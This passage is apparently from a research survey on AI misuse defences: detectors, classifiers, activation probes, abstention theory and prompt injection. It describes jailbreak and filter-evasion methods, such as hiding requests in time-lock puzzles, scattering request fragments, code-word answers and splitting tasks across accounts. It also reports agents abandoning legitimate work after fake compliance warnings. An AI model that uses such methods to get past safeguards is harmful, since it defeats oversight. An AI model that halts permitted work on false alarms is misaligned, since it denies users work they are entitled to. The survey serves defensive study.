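Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explained why so many promising results on images had not held up. He defined a detector as a system that either labels an image or rejects it. A detector is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within $\epsilon$. A detector that rejects everything is not robust because it rejects $x$ too.

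Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. The classifier handles a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$ as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.
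3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved the original image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, producing $\hat{x}$. The search in step 2 must then find an image the detector accepts, because the detector accepts $x$ and $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. The search may find a different image, but that image is also at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat{x}$. It therefore lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$, where every label the detector gives is correct.

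Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$, although this detector may reject more unaltered images. Leaving computation aside, the option to reject therefore doubles the distance a defence can cover but adds little else.

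#### Checking published claims

The theorem lets researchers compare a new detector with the best known classifiers. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. When a paper gave only separate error rates, he estimated robust accuracy conservatively by subtracting the rates of false positives, missed attacks and ordinary labelling errors from 100%. These are five of the results.

| Images | Largest change | Robust accuracy claimed with detection | Best classifier at half that change |
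|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Euclidean length of 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length of 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 per pixel value | At least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel value | At least 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | At least 66% | 79% |

The last row is plausible, but the others imply classifiers far better than any that existed. Twelve of the 14 detectors had at least one such implausible result. Another claim was clearly too good to be true because it covered changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance between an image of a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could have replaced one digit with another.

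Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, which is the most likely explanation. The theorem doesn't prove the claims wrong, because the classifier it implies would be far too slow to use. For a CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 4/255 per pixel value, step 2 could require searching about $10^{2931}$ images. Tramèr was still sceptical. His classifier needs no more training data than the detector does, and nobody knew how to turn extra computation into robustness without more data. OpenAI's later finding that longer reasoning did little against altered photographs fits this view.

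Results for detectors with proven guarantees closely match the theorem. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

Because of the computing cost, the theorem does not rule out a fast detector for a task on which no fast classifier is equally robust. The proof also relies on a measure of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure of a sticker's size lacks this property, and nobody has a suitable distance measure for the harmfulness of a text. The theorem covers only detectors that judge each input on its own, so it does not limit those that also consider the same user's earlier inputs.

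### Two limits from cryptography

#### Answering correctly without noticing the attack

A system that cannot recognise an attack might still answer correctly. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study this as a game. A trainer builds a model and gives it to an attacker, the attacker chooses an input, and a defender responds. In defence by detection, the defender must flag the input if the model's answer is wrong. In defence by mitigation, the defender may also work out a new answer, which must be correct unless the defender flags the input. Both kinds of defender may flag only a few ordinary inputs.

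For classification, a defence that detects attacks exists exactly when one that mitigates them does. A defender who can detect attacks can return the model's answer together with any flag. A defender who can mitigate them can compare the label produced by the mitigation with the model's and flag the input if they differ, since only one label is correct. This comparison fails when many answers are acceptable. For example, two good summaries of an article will rarely be identical, so the defender would flag almost every input.

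Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task on which a defender can mitigate attacks but cannot reliably detect them. Every input has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to an input at level $k$ is another input at level $k+\sqrt{k}$ or higher. A model trained on $K$ examples can handle inputs up to about level $K$. An attacker who feeds the model its own answers soon obtains an input that is too hard for the model. The defender can answer that input after seeing about $\sqrt{K}$ new examples, which is roughly a thousand if the model trained on a million. But encryption hides the input's difficulty, so no efficient detector can reliably identify the attack.

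The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools are secure: a type of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data, short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true, and signatures that nobody can forge. It also assumes an honest trainer who has not planted a backdoor. The result covers one artificial task. It does not show that writing or programming has the same structure, and it gives no method for making a chatbot respond safely to jailbreaks.

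#### A filter weaker than the model

Developers usually want a filter that needs much less computation than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which let anyone hide a message quickly but require a long series of calculations to reveal it.

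A program that writes text chooses randomly between possible words. In the proof, the attacker puts a harmful request inside a puzzle and uses the puzzle, instead of chance, to choose the words of a prompt that reads like a harmless one. The model recovers the puzzle from the choice of words, solves it and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle, or even distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

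This requires secure time-lock puzzles, a wide variety of harmless prompts and a filter that has no access to the model's internals. A slower filter might succeed. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that defeat any filter with a realistic running time, but these require the model to cooperate with the attackers, for example by sharing a secret key.

Checking the model's answers has a similar limit. Ball and colleagues show that a model's harmful outputs can be indistinguishable from another model's harmless ones, even to a filter that runs longer than the model. They define harm by a standard that the filter cannot consult, so the result is much more relevant to answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan, than to a clear recipe for a poison.

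The theorems show that certain models exist, but not that developers are likely to build one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that seemingly contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later caused real damage, such as when attackers stole more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Their proofs also cover only filters outside the model. A detector that reads the model's internal calculations could, in principle, use work the model has already done, such as opening the puzzle.

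### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the filters that Anthropic developed to stop universal jailbreaks. The method starts from a "constitution", here a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content:

1. Developers write the rules in ordinary language. They might allow recipes for mustard, for example, but forbid recipes for mustard gas.
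2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers that cover each rule.
3. Other programs translate and rephrase this text or put it in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. Developers use the results, together with harmless text, to train one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs.
5. The output classifier updates its score after every token and stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold.

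Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak for a prototype. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, too many for a usable product.

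An improved version reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. If one request in 100,000 were an attack, this increase would mean about 380 extra refusals for each attack. The increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true figure is uncertain.

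Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also describes a public test in which people tried to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood their attacks for five days. By the end of the week, 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours on the test, and four had obtained detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which gave them more help than a real attacker could expect. Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the test.

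#### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that later tests revealed. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, such as a program, and asked the model to reassemble them. Others had the model answer in code words, which looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. In both cases, the model had information that a classifier lacked. This is a simple, practical version of the problem that Ball and colleagues describe.

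These attacks also made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The large difference suggests that attackers could find others that reduce capability less.

Anthropic addressed this by using a single classifier to assess the answer together with the question. This took more compute, so the team added a lightweight first check that passes suspicious conversations to the larger classifier. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a tiny classifier that runs on the model's internal activations.

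| System | Cost of the safeguards | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

*Costs are relative to the first system. A serious jailbreak answers more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.*

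The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. In real traffic, the probe passed only about 5.5% of conversations to the more compute-intensive classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073%, is a fairer baseline. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it.

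The evidence on robustness is weaker. In about 1,736 hours of red-teaming, testers found one serious jailbreak of the final system and no universal one. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems' combined rate was less than half the oldest system's, but the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Expert red-teamers and automated attacks have also found universal jailbreaks for versions of these classifiers (Cunningham and colleagues; Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*).

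### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes each token, it calculates thousands of numbers called activations. The simplest probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds them up and turns the total into a probability of harm:

$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot h_t+b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The model has already calculated $h_t$, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

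Training a probe to stop an answer partway is harder, because each training label covers a whole conversation. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens the probe rates as most harmful, so the probe can give the opening a low score with little penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so a single odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm.

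Errors also overlapped less between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone.

#### Google's tests on cyberattacks

Google DeepMind has used probes to protect its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues compared probes with language models instructed to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows the probe they selected for further tests, which cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model listed beside it.

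| Type of input | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Questions about computer security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long texts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that build up over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
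| Requests that another model had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither detector was consistently better. A simpler probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99% of the attacks in very long texts, because the harmless material diluted the signal. The selected probe avoids this by using the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens.

Combining the probe with Gemini worked better than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The combined system accepted the probe's decision when the probe's score was clearly high or low, and passed the remaining 8% of cases to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues caution that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

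#### Finding the harmful part of a long session

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Beam, a large language model from Reflection AI. The probe carries a running memory of the session from one token to the next. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from agents' work so it could learn where in a session harm occurs.

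| Threshold set to flag at most | Harmful passages caught | Sessions with harmful content caught | Separate set of harmless coding sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of harmless sessions | 93.1% | 94.1% | 0.56% |
| 1% of harmless sessions | 65.0% | 80.2% | 0.09% |

At the 5% setting, a separate language model, Kimi K3, caught only 72.7% of the harmful passages. The harmless sessions used to set the thresholds were difficult cases, so the probe flagged far fewer of the 3,217 ordinary coding sessions in the last column. Even at these lower rates, if one session in 100,000 were harmful, the probe would raise roughly 600 false alarms for each true one at the looser setting and 110 at the stricter one.

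An alarm can also come too late. Of 2,828 sessions with harmful content, 795 received their first flag only after the first harmful passage, and 168 never received one. These figures depend on labels from a language model, which may have missed some harm.

The probe slowed Beam only slightly. With 64 simultaneous users, it reduced output speed by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own.

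Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated red-teamer had used successfully against Beam. If flagged attacks count as blocked, the probe cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, the probe still failed to flag at least one successful attack. The red-teamer had received no feedback from the probe, so the test does not show how well the probe would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

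### Watching a series of attempts

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but they also trigger more flags. If the detector from the earlier example catches 99% of attacks and every attack it misses succeeds, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in 69 independent attempts, but will trigger about 68 flags. If each harmless message has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless user who sends 100 messages has only about one chance in 14 million of triggering five or more flags. A service that closes an account after five flags would close almost no harmless users' accounts, and would cut the attacker's chance of success to about 5% per account.

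False alarms cluster around certain people. Google's probe flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, so a security engineer who asked 100 of them would trigger about seven flags. A fair rule must consider what a person normally works on. The protection also depends largely on how hard it is to open new accounts, because an attacker with 14 of them would again have an even chance of success.

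#### Similar queries

Researchers first developed this approach for images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that an attacker who cannot see inside a classifier often has to send a long series of nearly identical images to find out which changes help fool it. This series does not look like normal use, even though each query may look harmless.

A stateful detector stores past queries and compares each new one with the most similar query in its records (*AdvQDet*, 2024). *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a version in which the service blocks a user who sends too many similar queries, so an attacker must open another account to continue. The detector does not need to know what an adversarial image looks like, so it may catch an unfamiliar attack if the attacker has to find it by querying the live system.

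The 2019 paper also proposed a general counter-strategy of disguising the connection between successive queries. A detector can respond by treating less similar queries as suspicious, but it will then flag more ordinary users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tries to ease this trade-off by also tracking how the classifier's confidence changes over a series of queries. On mixtures of harmless and malicious queries, the method caught essentially all the attack sequences with a false positive rate of 6%. An earlier method caught 97% with a false positive rate of 42%. Even 6% is far too high for blocking users automatically if attacks are rare.

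None of this helps if the attacker searches on a private copy of a similar model and sends only the finished attack.

#### Requests that are harmless on their own

For chatbots, the useful evidence is often the shared purpose of a series of requests. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes monitors that run across all the company's products with frontier models. According to *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI's research suggests that making a biological weapon would probably require asking questions over weeks or months. That would give a monitor many chances to detect a pattern.

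An attacker can make a forbidden task harder to detect by dividing it into questions that each look acceptable. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested this with attackers who could also use weaker models. Splitting up the task worked better than the best jailbreaks tested. A monitor that looked for suspicious groups of requests across many conversations reduced misuse, but the attackers could still often evade it.

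The monitor's task becomes harder still if every question comes from a different account. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten refusal policies. Each was allowed to refuse at most 1% of requests of the kind attackers were using and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. When attackers used new accounts that nobody could link, every policy either failed to stop them or refused too many requests, even one with privileged information about exactly which operation each request served. A useful defence was possible if the accounts formed lasting, recognisable groups.

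Sun and colleagues conclude that a service facing such attackers needs more than the text of requests, such as a reliable way to link accounts, a cost for opening new ones, or control over how people use the answers. Checking identity would make attacks more expensive, but it would also take anonymity away from harmless users, who are nearly everyone checked.

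## Declining to decide

A system that flags an input as suspicious can abstain, which means declining to decide and either using a safe default or passing the case to a person. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) traces the idea to Chi-Keung Chow, who in 1957 analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections.

A system that may abstain can offer stronger guarantees than one that must always answer. Suppose an image filter has learned from a million ordinary pictures, and an attacker sends a kind of picture that was not among them. Two rules may fit the million examples equally well but disagree about the new picture. A filter that must answer has to guess, and the attacker can keep resubmitting any picture the filter gets wrong.

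A system could avoid all errors by rejecting everything, so a meaningful guarantee has to limit two quantities:

$$\text{err}=\Pr_{x\sim Q}\left[x\in S \text{ and } h(x)\neq f(x)\right]\qquad \text{rej}=\Pr_{x\sim P}\left[x\notin S\right]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs, $Q$ is the distribution of the inputs that actually arrive, $S$ is the set of inputs the system accepts, $h(x)$ is its answer and $f(x)$ is the correct answer. The error rate is the share of arriving inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong. The rejection rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the system rejects. It leaves out other inputs because a system that receives only incomprehensible inputs should reject them all.

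### A guarantee against any input

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved that both rates can be low even if the attacker may submit anything. In its main setting, the learner receives $n$ labelled ordinary examples and picks a classifier $h$ that fits them all. The attacker, who knows $h$, takes $n$ fresh ordinary inputs and replaces as many as they like. The learner then sees the whole batch without labels and decides which inputs to accept. Tramèr's theorem about detectors does not apply because this learner sees all the attacks together before it decides on any of them.

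The algorithm, called Rejectron, looks for inputs on which classifiers that fit the training examples disagree:

1. Accept every input to begin with.
2. Search the permitted class of classifiers for one that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, counting only inputs that are still accepted.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and search again.
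4. Stop when there is no such classifier.

The correct rule $f$ belongs to the permitted class and agrees with $h$ on every training example. If $h$ were wrong on accepted inputs making up more than $\epsilon$ of the batch, the search would find $f$ in step 2 and continue. The error rate is therefore at most $\epsilon$ when the search stops.

Needless rejections are rare because the algorithm never rejects a training example, and ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution. Each round also removes more than $\epsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds and the final rejection rule is fairly simple. A simple rule that spares all $n$ training examples will probably spare most other ordinary inputs too. The rejection rate is at most about $d/(n\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class of classifiers can label in every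 possible way. Lowering $\epsilon$ reduces errors but allows more rejections. The two limits are equal when

$$\epsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. With $d=100$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, this gives $\sqrt{0.0001}$, or 1%, for each rate. The theorem's constants and logarithms raise the guaranteed figure to about 6.5%.

Without an attacker, the corresponding estimate is $d/n$, or 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no method can improve on $\sqrt{d/n}$ by more than a constant factor. For such a class with $d=100$, 99.9999% reliability would take about 100 trillion labelled examples and as many unlabelled test inputs.

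The limit also applies to the batch as a whole. If 1% of the inputs come from an attacker, a 1% error rate allows every attack to succeed.

In a small experiment on handwritten letters, a simulated attacker found a misread example of each letter and submitted thousands of nearly identical copies. SelectiveNet, a network designed to abstain when unsure, accepted most of the copies and misread them. A simplified version of the new method kept both rates low by training a second classifier to distinguish the batch from the training data.

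### The distance from a deployed chatbot

The theorem's assumptions suit a platform that checks a day's uploads overnight better than a chatbot, which must answer within seconds and so cannot wait for a large batch of future requests. Many of a chatbot's answers also have no single correct label. The search in step 2 can take too much computation to be practical, even for simple classes. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, so the limit for a network with billions of weights and a few million labelled examples would exceed 100% and be useless.

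The permitted class must also contain a perfect classifier. If the best classifier in the class still errs on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no method can guarantee that errors and needless rejections both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 3.5% when $\eta$ is 1%. The method in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) has a similar trade-off. If it may needlessly reject a share $1/R$ of ordinary inputs, its error limit includes $R$ times the training error. With a training error of 1% and $R=10$, the allowed rejection rate is 10% and the error limit is also about 10%.

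Later work by Edelman and Goel (2026), *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, drops the need for a batch and studies inputs that arrive one at a time, some ordinary and some from an attacker. The learner sees the correct label after each decision but never finds out which inputs were attacks. If it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can keep its total of errors and needless rejections to about $d^2\log T$ after $T$ inputs. If it does not, then for some very simple classes it cannot keep this total below about $\sqrt{T}$. With $d=1$ and a million inputs, the two totals are roughly 14 and 1,000, ignoring constants. In the proof of the second result, the inputs come in about $\sqrt{T}$ phases and the learner cannot tell which phase is the ordinary one, so abstaining always risks rejecting an ordinary input and answering always risks an error.

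*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops the requirement for a perfect rule and covers some neural networks. Over $T$ inputs, one setting of its algorithm limits needless rejections, and errors beyond those of the best classifier in the class, to about $T^{2/3}$ each, apart from factors that depend on the class. For a million inputs, that is about 10,000 of each. A variant needs correct labels only for the inputs it answers. A chatbot rarely gets even those labels, because a user who has extracted dangerous instructions will not report it.

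### Answers that state their conditions

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that gives a conditional guarantee for each answer when an attacker corrupts the training data. The learner gives a label and a level $\eta$, and the label is certain to be correct if the true rule is in the permitted class and the attacker corrupted at most a share $\eta$ of the training examples. A low error rate across many inputs can't guarantee that a particular answer is right.

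Suppose a spam filter has 10,000 training examples. The best permitted classifier that calls a certain email harmless disagrees with 20 of them, and the best one that calls it spam disagrees with 300. If the attacker corrupted fewer than 300 examples, the true rule disagrees with fewer than 300, so it must call the email harmless. The filter can therefore answer "harmless" with a level just under 3%.

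This is stronger than a certificate, since a filter that calls every email harmless would earn certificates for all its mistakes.

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to attacks on the input. Each answer comes with a distance, and is correct if the attacker moved the input by less than that distance and the true rule is in the class of classifiers the learner considers. When the goal is to recover the original input's label, the learner checks that all classifiers that fit the training data agree throughout the region around the input. An attacker can still push an input towards a region where these classifiers disagree, which shortens the guaranteed distance or makes the learner abstain.

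These guarantees depend on the permitted class of classifiers. Blum and Saless (*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, 2024) point out that the 2022 guarantee becomes empty if the class is very flexible. Whenever two classifiers in the class fit all the training data but disagree about an input, the learner has to abstain on it. Large neural networks can fit almost any labelling, so a learner that considered all of them would abstain on nearly everything new. Restricting the class fixes this, but someone then has to justify assuming that the true rule belongs to the smaller class.

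### Rejecting a whole batch

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for guarantees that can be computed in reasonable time. Their learner sees labelled training examples and an unlabelled batch of new inputs, then either rejects the entire batch or accepts it and supplies a classifier. With high probability, any classifier it supplies has a low error rate on new inputs, and it accepts the batch if they follow the same distribution as the training inputs. The new inputs can be anything, but the training inputs must follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction.

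One version of the test compares moments, which are averages of the input values and of products of up to $k$ of them. If the moments of the batch match those of the training distribution, the learner fits a polynomial to the training data and uses it as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so matching enough moments ensures that its average is nearly the same on both sets. If the fitted polynomial is close to a good polynomial approximation of the true rule on the training data, it will also be close to that approximation on the new inputs.

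*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to neural networks. Its algorithm is efficient for one type of network with a single hidden layer if the training inputs are bounded and well behaved, but the running time grows very quickly with the number of layers.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) shows how to turn a method that rejects whole batches into one that rejects single inputs. When the original method rejects a batch, it has found a difference between the batch and the training data. Running it repeatedly divides the possible inputs into regions, and the new method rejects any input in a region that contains almost only new inputs. The conversion needs a batch method that works for every training distribution. An efficient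 method of that kind would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even if it handled only linear classifiers, so some assumption about the training data seems unavoidable.

Imperfect labels weaken the guarantee here as well. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) notes that the standard guarantee allows three times the best achievable error even when the data distribution has not shifted. If the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time, a learner could be wrong 15% of the time and still meet the guarantee. Stavropoulos proposes a stricter guarantee that removes this weakness.

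An attacker may want to cause rejections rather than errors. The learner is guaranteed to accept a batch only if its distribution matches the training data, so an attacker who adds enough strange inputs may get all the ordinary ones rejected too.

### Choosing what happens next

If a wrong decision costs $c_e$ and an abstention costs $c_r$, a system should abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds $c_r/c_e$. For a bank that loses \$10,000 on a fraudulent payment and pays \$20 for a review, the threshold is 0.2%. The chance of error is hard to estimate, especially when someone has chosen the input to make the estimate too low. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) develops rules based on likelihood ratios that consistently beat earlier ones on image and language tasks. It concentrates on data whose distribution has shifted, which is easier to handle than an attacker who adapts to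 the rule.

When a system declines to decide, what happens next also has to be safe. A bank can hold a payment, and an email service can quarantine an attachment. A phone that doesn't recognise its owner's face can require a passcode, but a thief who can't fool the camera can then try to guess the code. The fallback needs to be at least as hard to attack as the decision it replaces. This applies to human reviewers too, who can also be deceived and may have less information about a case than the system had.

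Refusals also harm honest users, and may harm some more than others, because a system tends to classify people as unusual if its training data contained few like them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstention could harm such groups and give developers an excuse not to collect better data. Offering a weaker service instead of refusing is sometimes a good compromise. For instance, Claude Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model.

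### Attacks that make a system stop

An attacker can use abstention to overload a system's human reviewers. Rejectron limits needless rejections of ordinary inputs, but nothing limits rejections of the attacker's inputs. If an attacker submits 100,000 strange inputs and each review takes two minutes, the reviewers face more than 3,300 hours of extra work. The operator must then approve cases without review, which helps a fraudster, or delay everyone or refuse cases automatically, either of which helps a saboteur. Limits on each account and separate queues for trusted users help, unless the attacker can open many accounts.

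A single false warning can stop an AI agent. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) placed fake notices of an urgent compliance hold in material that agents read during legitimate work. The table covers 51 tasks and shows how often agents failed, with the notice present, at tasks they had completed without it.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to put caution first |
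|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Telling the agents to be careful made the attack much more effective. Gemini's failures rose from 5 to 44, although it still completed 96% of tasks when there was no fake notice. Each task ran only once per condition. Some failures may have had other causes, particularly for GPT-5.4, which also completed fewer ordinary tasks when told to be cautious.

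Xiao then labelled each piece of material by how far the agent should trust it, and told the agents to check warnings against official records. On 15 document tasks with the fake notice, the agents had completed between 13% and 33% under the cautious instructions. With the labels and checks, DeepSeek and Gemini completed all 15 tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 73%. On 16 publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. Xiao supplied the trust labels, but a real system would have to establish them. When an attacker could change the official records, the agents stopped in at least 93% of cases, which was correct given the records' contents.

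The agents also seem to respond partly to alarming language. In seven tasks with a legal hold that should have stopped the agent, DeepSeek always stopped when the text was worded as a warning and never when it stated the same facts plainly. This is a small sample, and the pattern did not hold consistently in the publishing tasks. If the pattern is real, an attacker could use alarming language to stop legitimate work, and agents could miss a real danger that is described plainly.

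Unnecessary stopping is easy to miss in a safety test. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, reports only 100 refusals in 37,836 agent runs. In 98 of them, the agent did no useful work instead of ignoring the attack and continuing its task. Some agents stopped because they believed a fake business rule, which may have been what the attacker wanted. PIPETTE's developers also had to deal with agents that quit early.

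Other agents answer when they should decline. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions that their search tool could not answer. Three of the agents abstained on an average of 24.4% of these questions, which rose to 83.7% when the tool declined to answer. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. Stopping when the tool declines prevents many false answers if the tool is trustworthy, but an attacker who controls the tool could make it decline in order to stop the agent's work. An agent therefore needs some way to judge whether a reason to stop is genuine, and an attacker can try to corrupt that judgment too.

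### When stopping is dangerous

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended Rejectron to systems that act over many steps. The learner has full recordings of an expert in one environment, and recordings from a new environment that show the situations but not the expert's actions. It follows one policy that fits the full recordings, and stops at the first step where that policy disagrees with any of a small set of alternatives that fit them equally well. The method rarely stops in the original environment, and in the new one it performs nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

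The guarantee ignores any harm that occurs after the system declines to decide. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that was trained only on dry roads, drives into a blizzard and safely pulls over. But pulling over requires driving on ice, in conditions the car has just classified as unfamiliar.

At 30 metres a second, or 108 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road needs

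$$\frac{30}{7}\approx 4.3\text{ seconds}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{30^2}{2\times 7}\approx 64\text{ metres}$$

to stop. It must keep steering for all of that time, and it may end up stationary in front of fast traffic. An attacker who can make it doubt what it sees could cause a crash without making it misread anything. An aircraft about to land or a robot in the middle of an operation has the same problem, because doing nothing is also a decision with consequences. In such tasks a person often cannot take over in time, so the routine that brings the system to a safe state has to work under attack, with no option to decline.

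## Limiting the harm a deceived model can do

Training, filters and abstention make attacks less likely to succeed, but some still will. Developers can also limit what an attacker gains by deceiving a model. Less then depends on the model's decisions, although they are no more reliable.

In December 2025, OpenAI and David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, both accepted that prompt injection will persist. OpenAI compared it to scams aimed at people and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C gave a technical reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this by fixing the structure of a command before they insert the visitor's text, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model does not separate instructions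 from data in this way. It receives both as a single stream of tokens and predicts the next one, so prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be.

In June 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, still considered prompt injection an "unresolved problem". OpenAI's GPT-Red researchers took a similar view in July.

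David C recommends limiting a model to a person's privileges while it processes information from that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to the user's bank account than the stranger has. This rule is safe, but it prevents the assistant from paying an invoice that arrives by email.

### Separating the plan from the data

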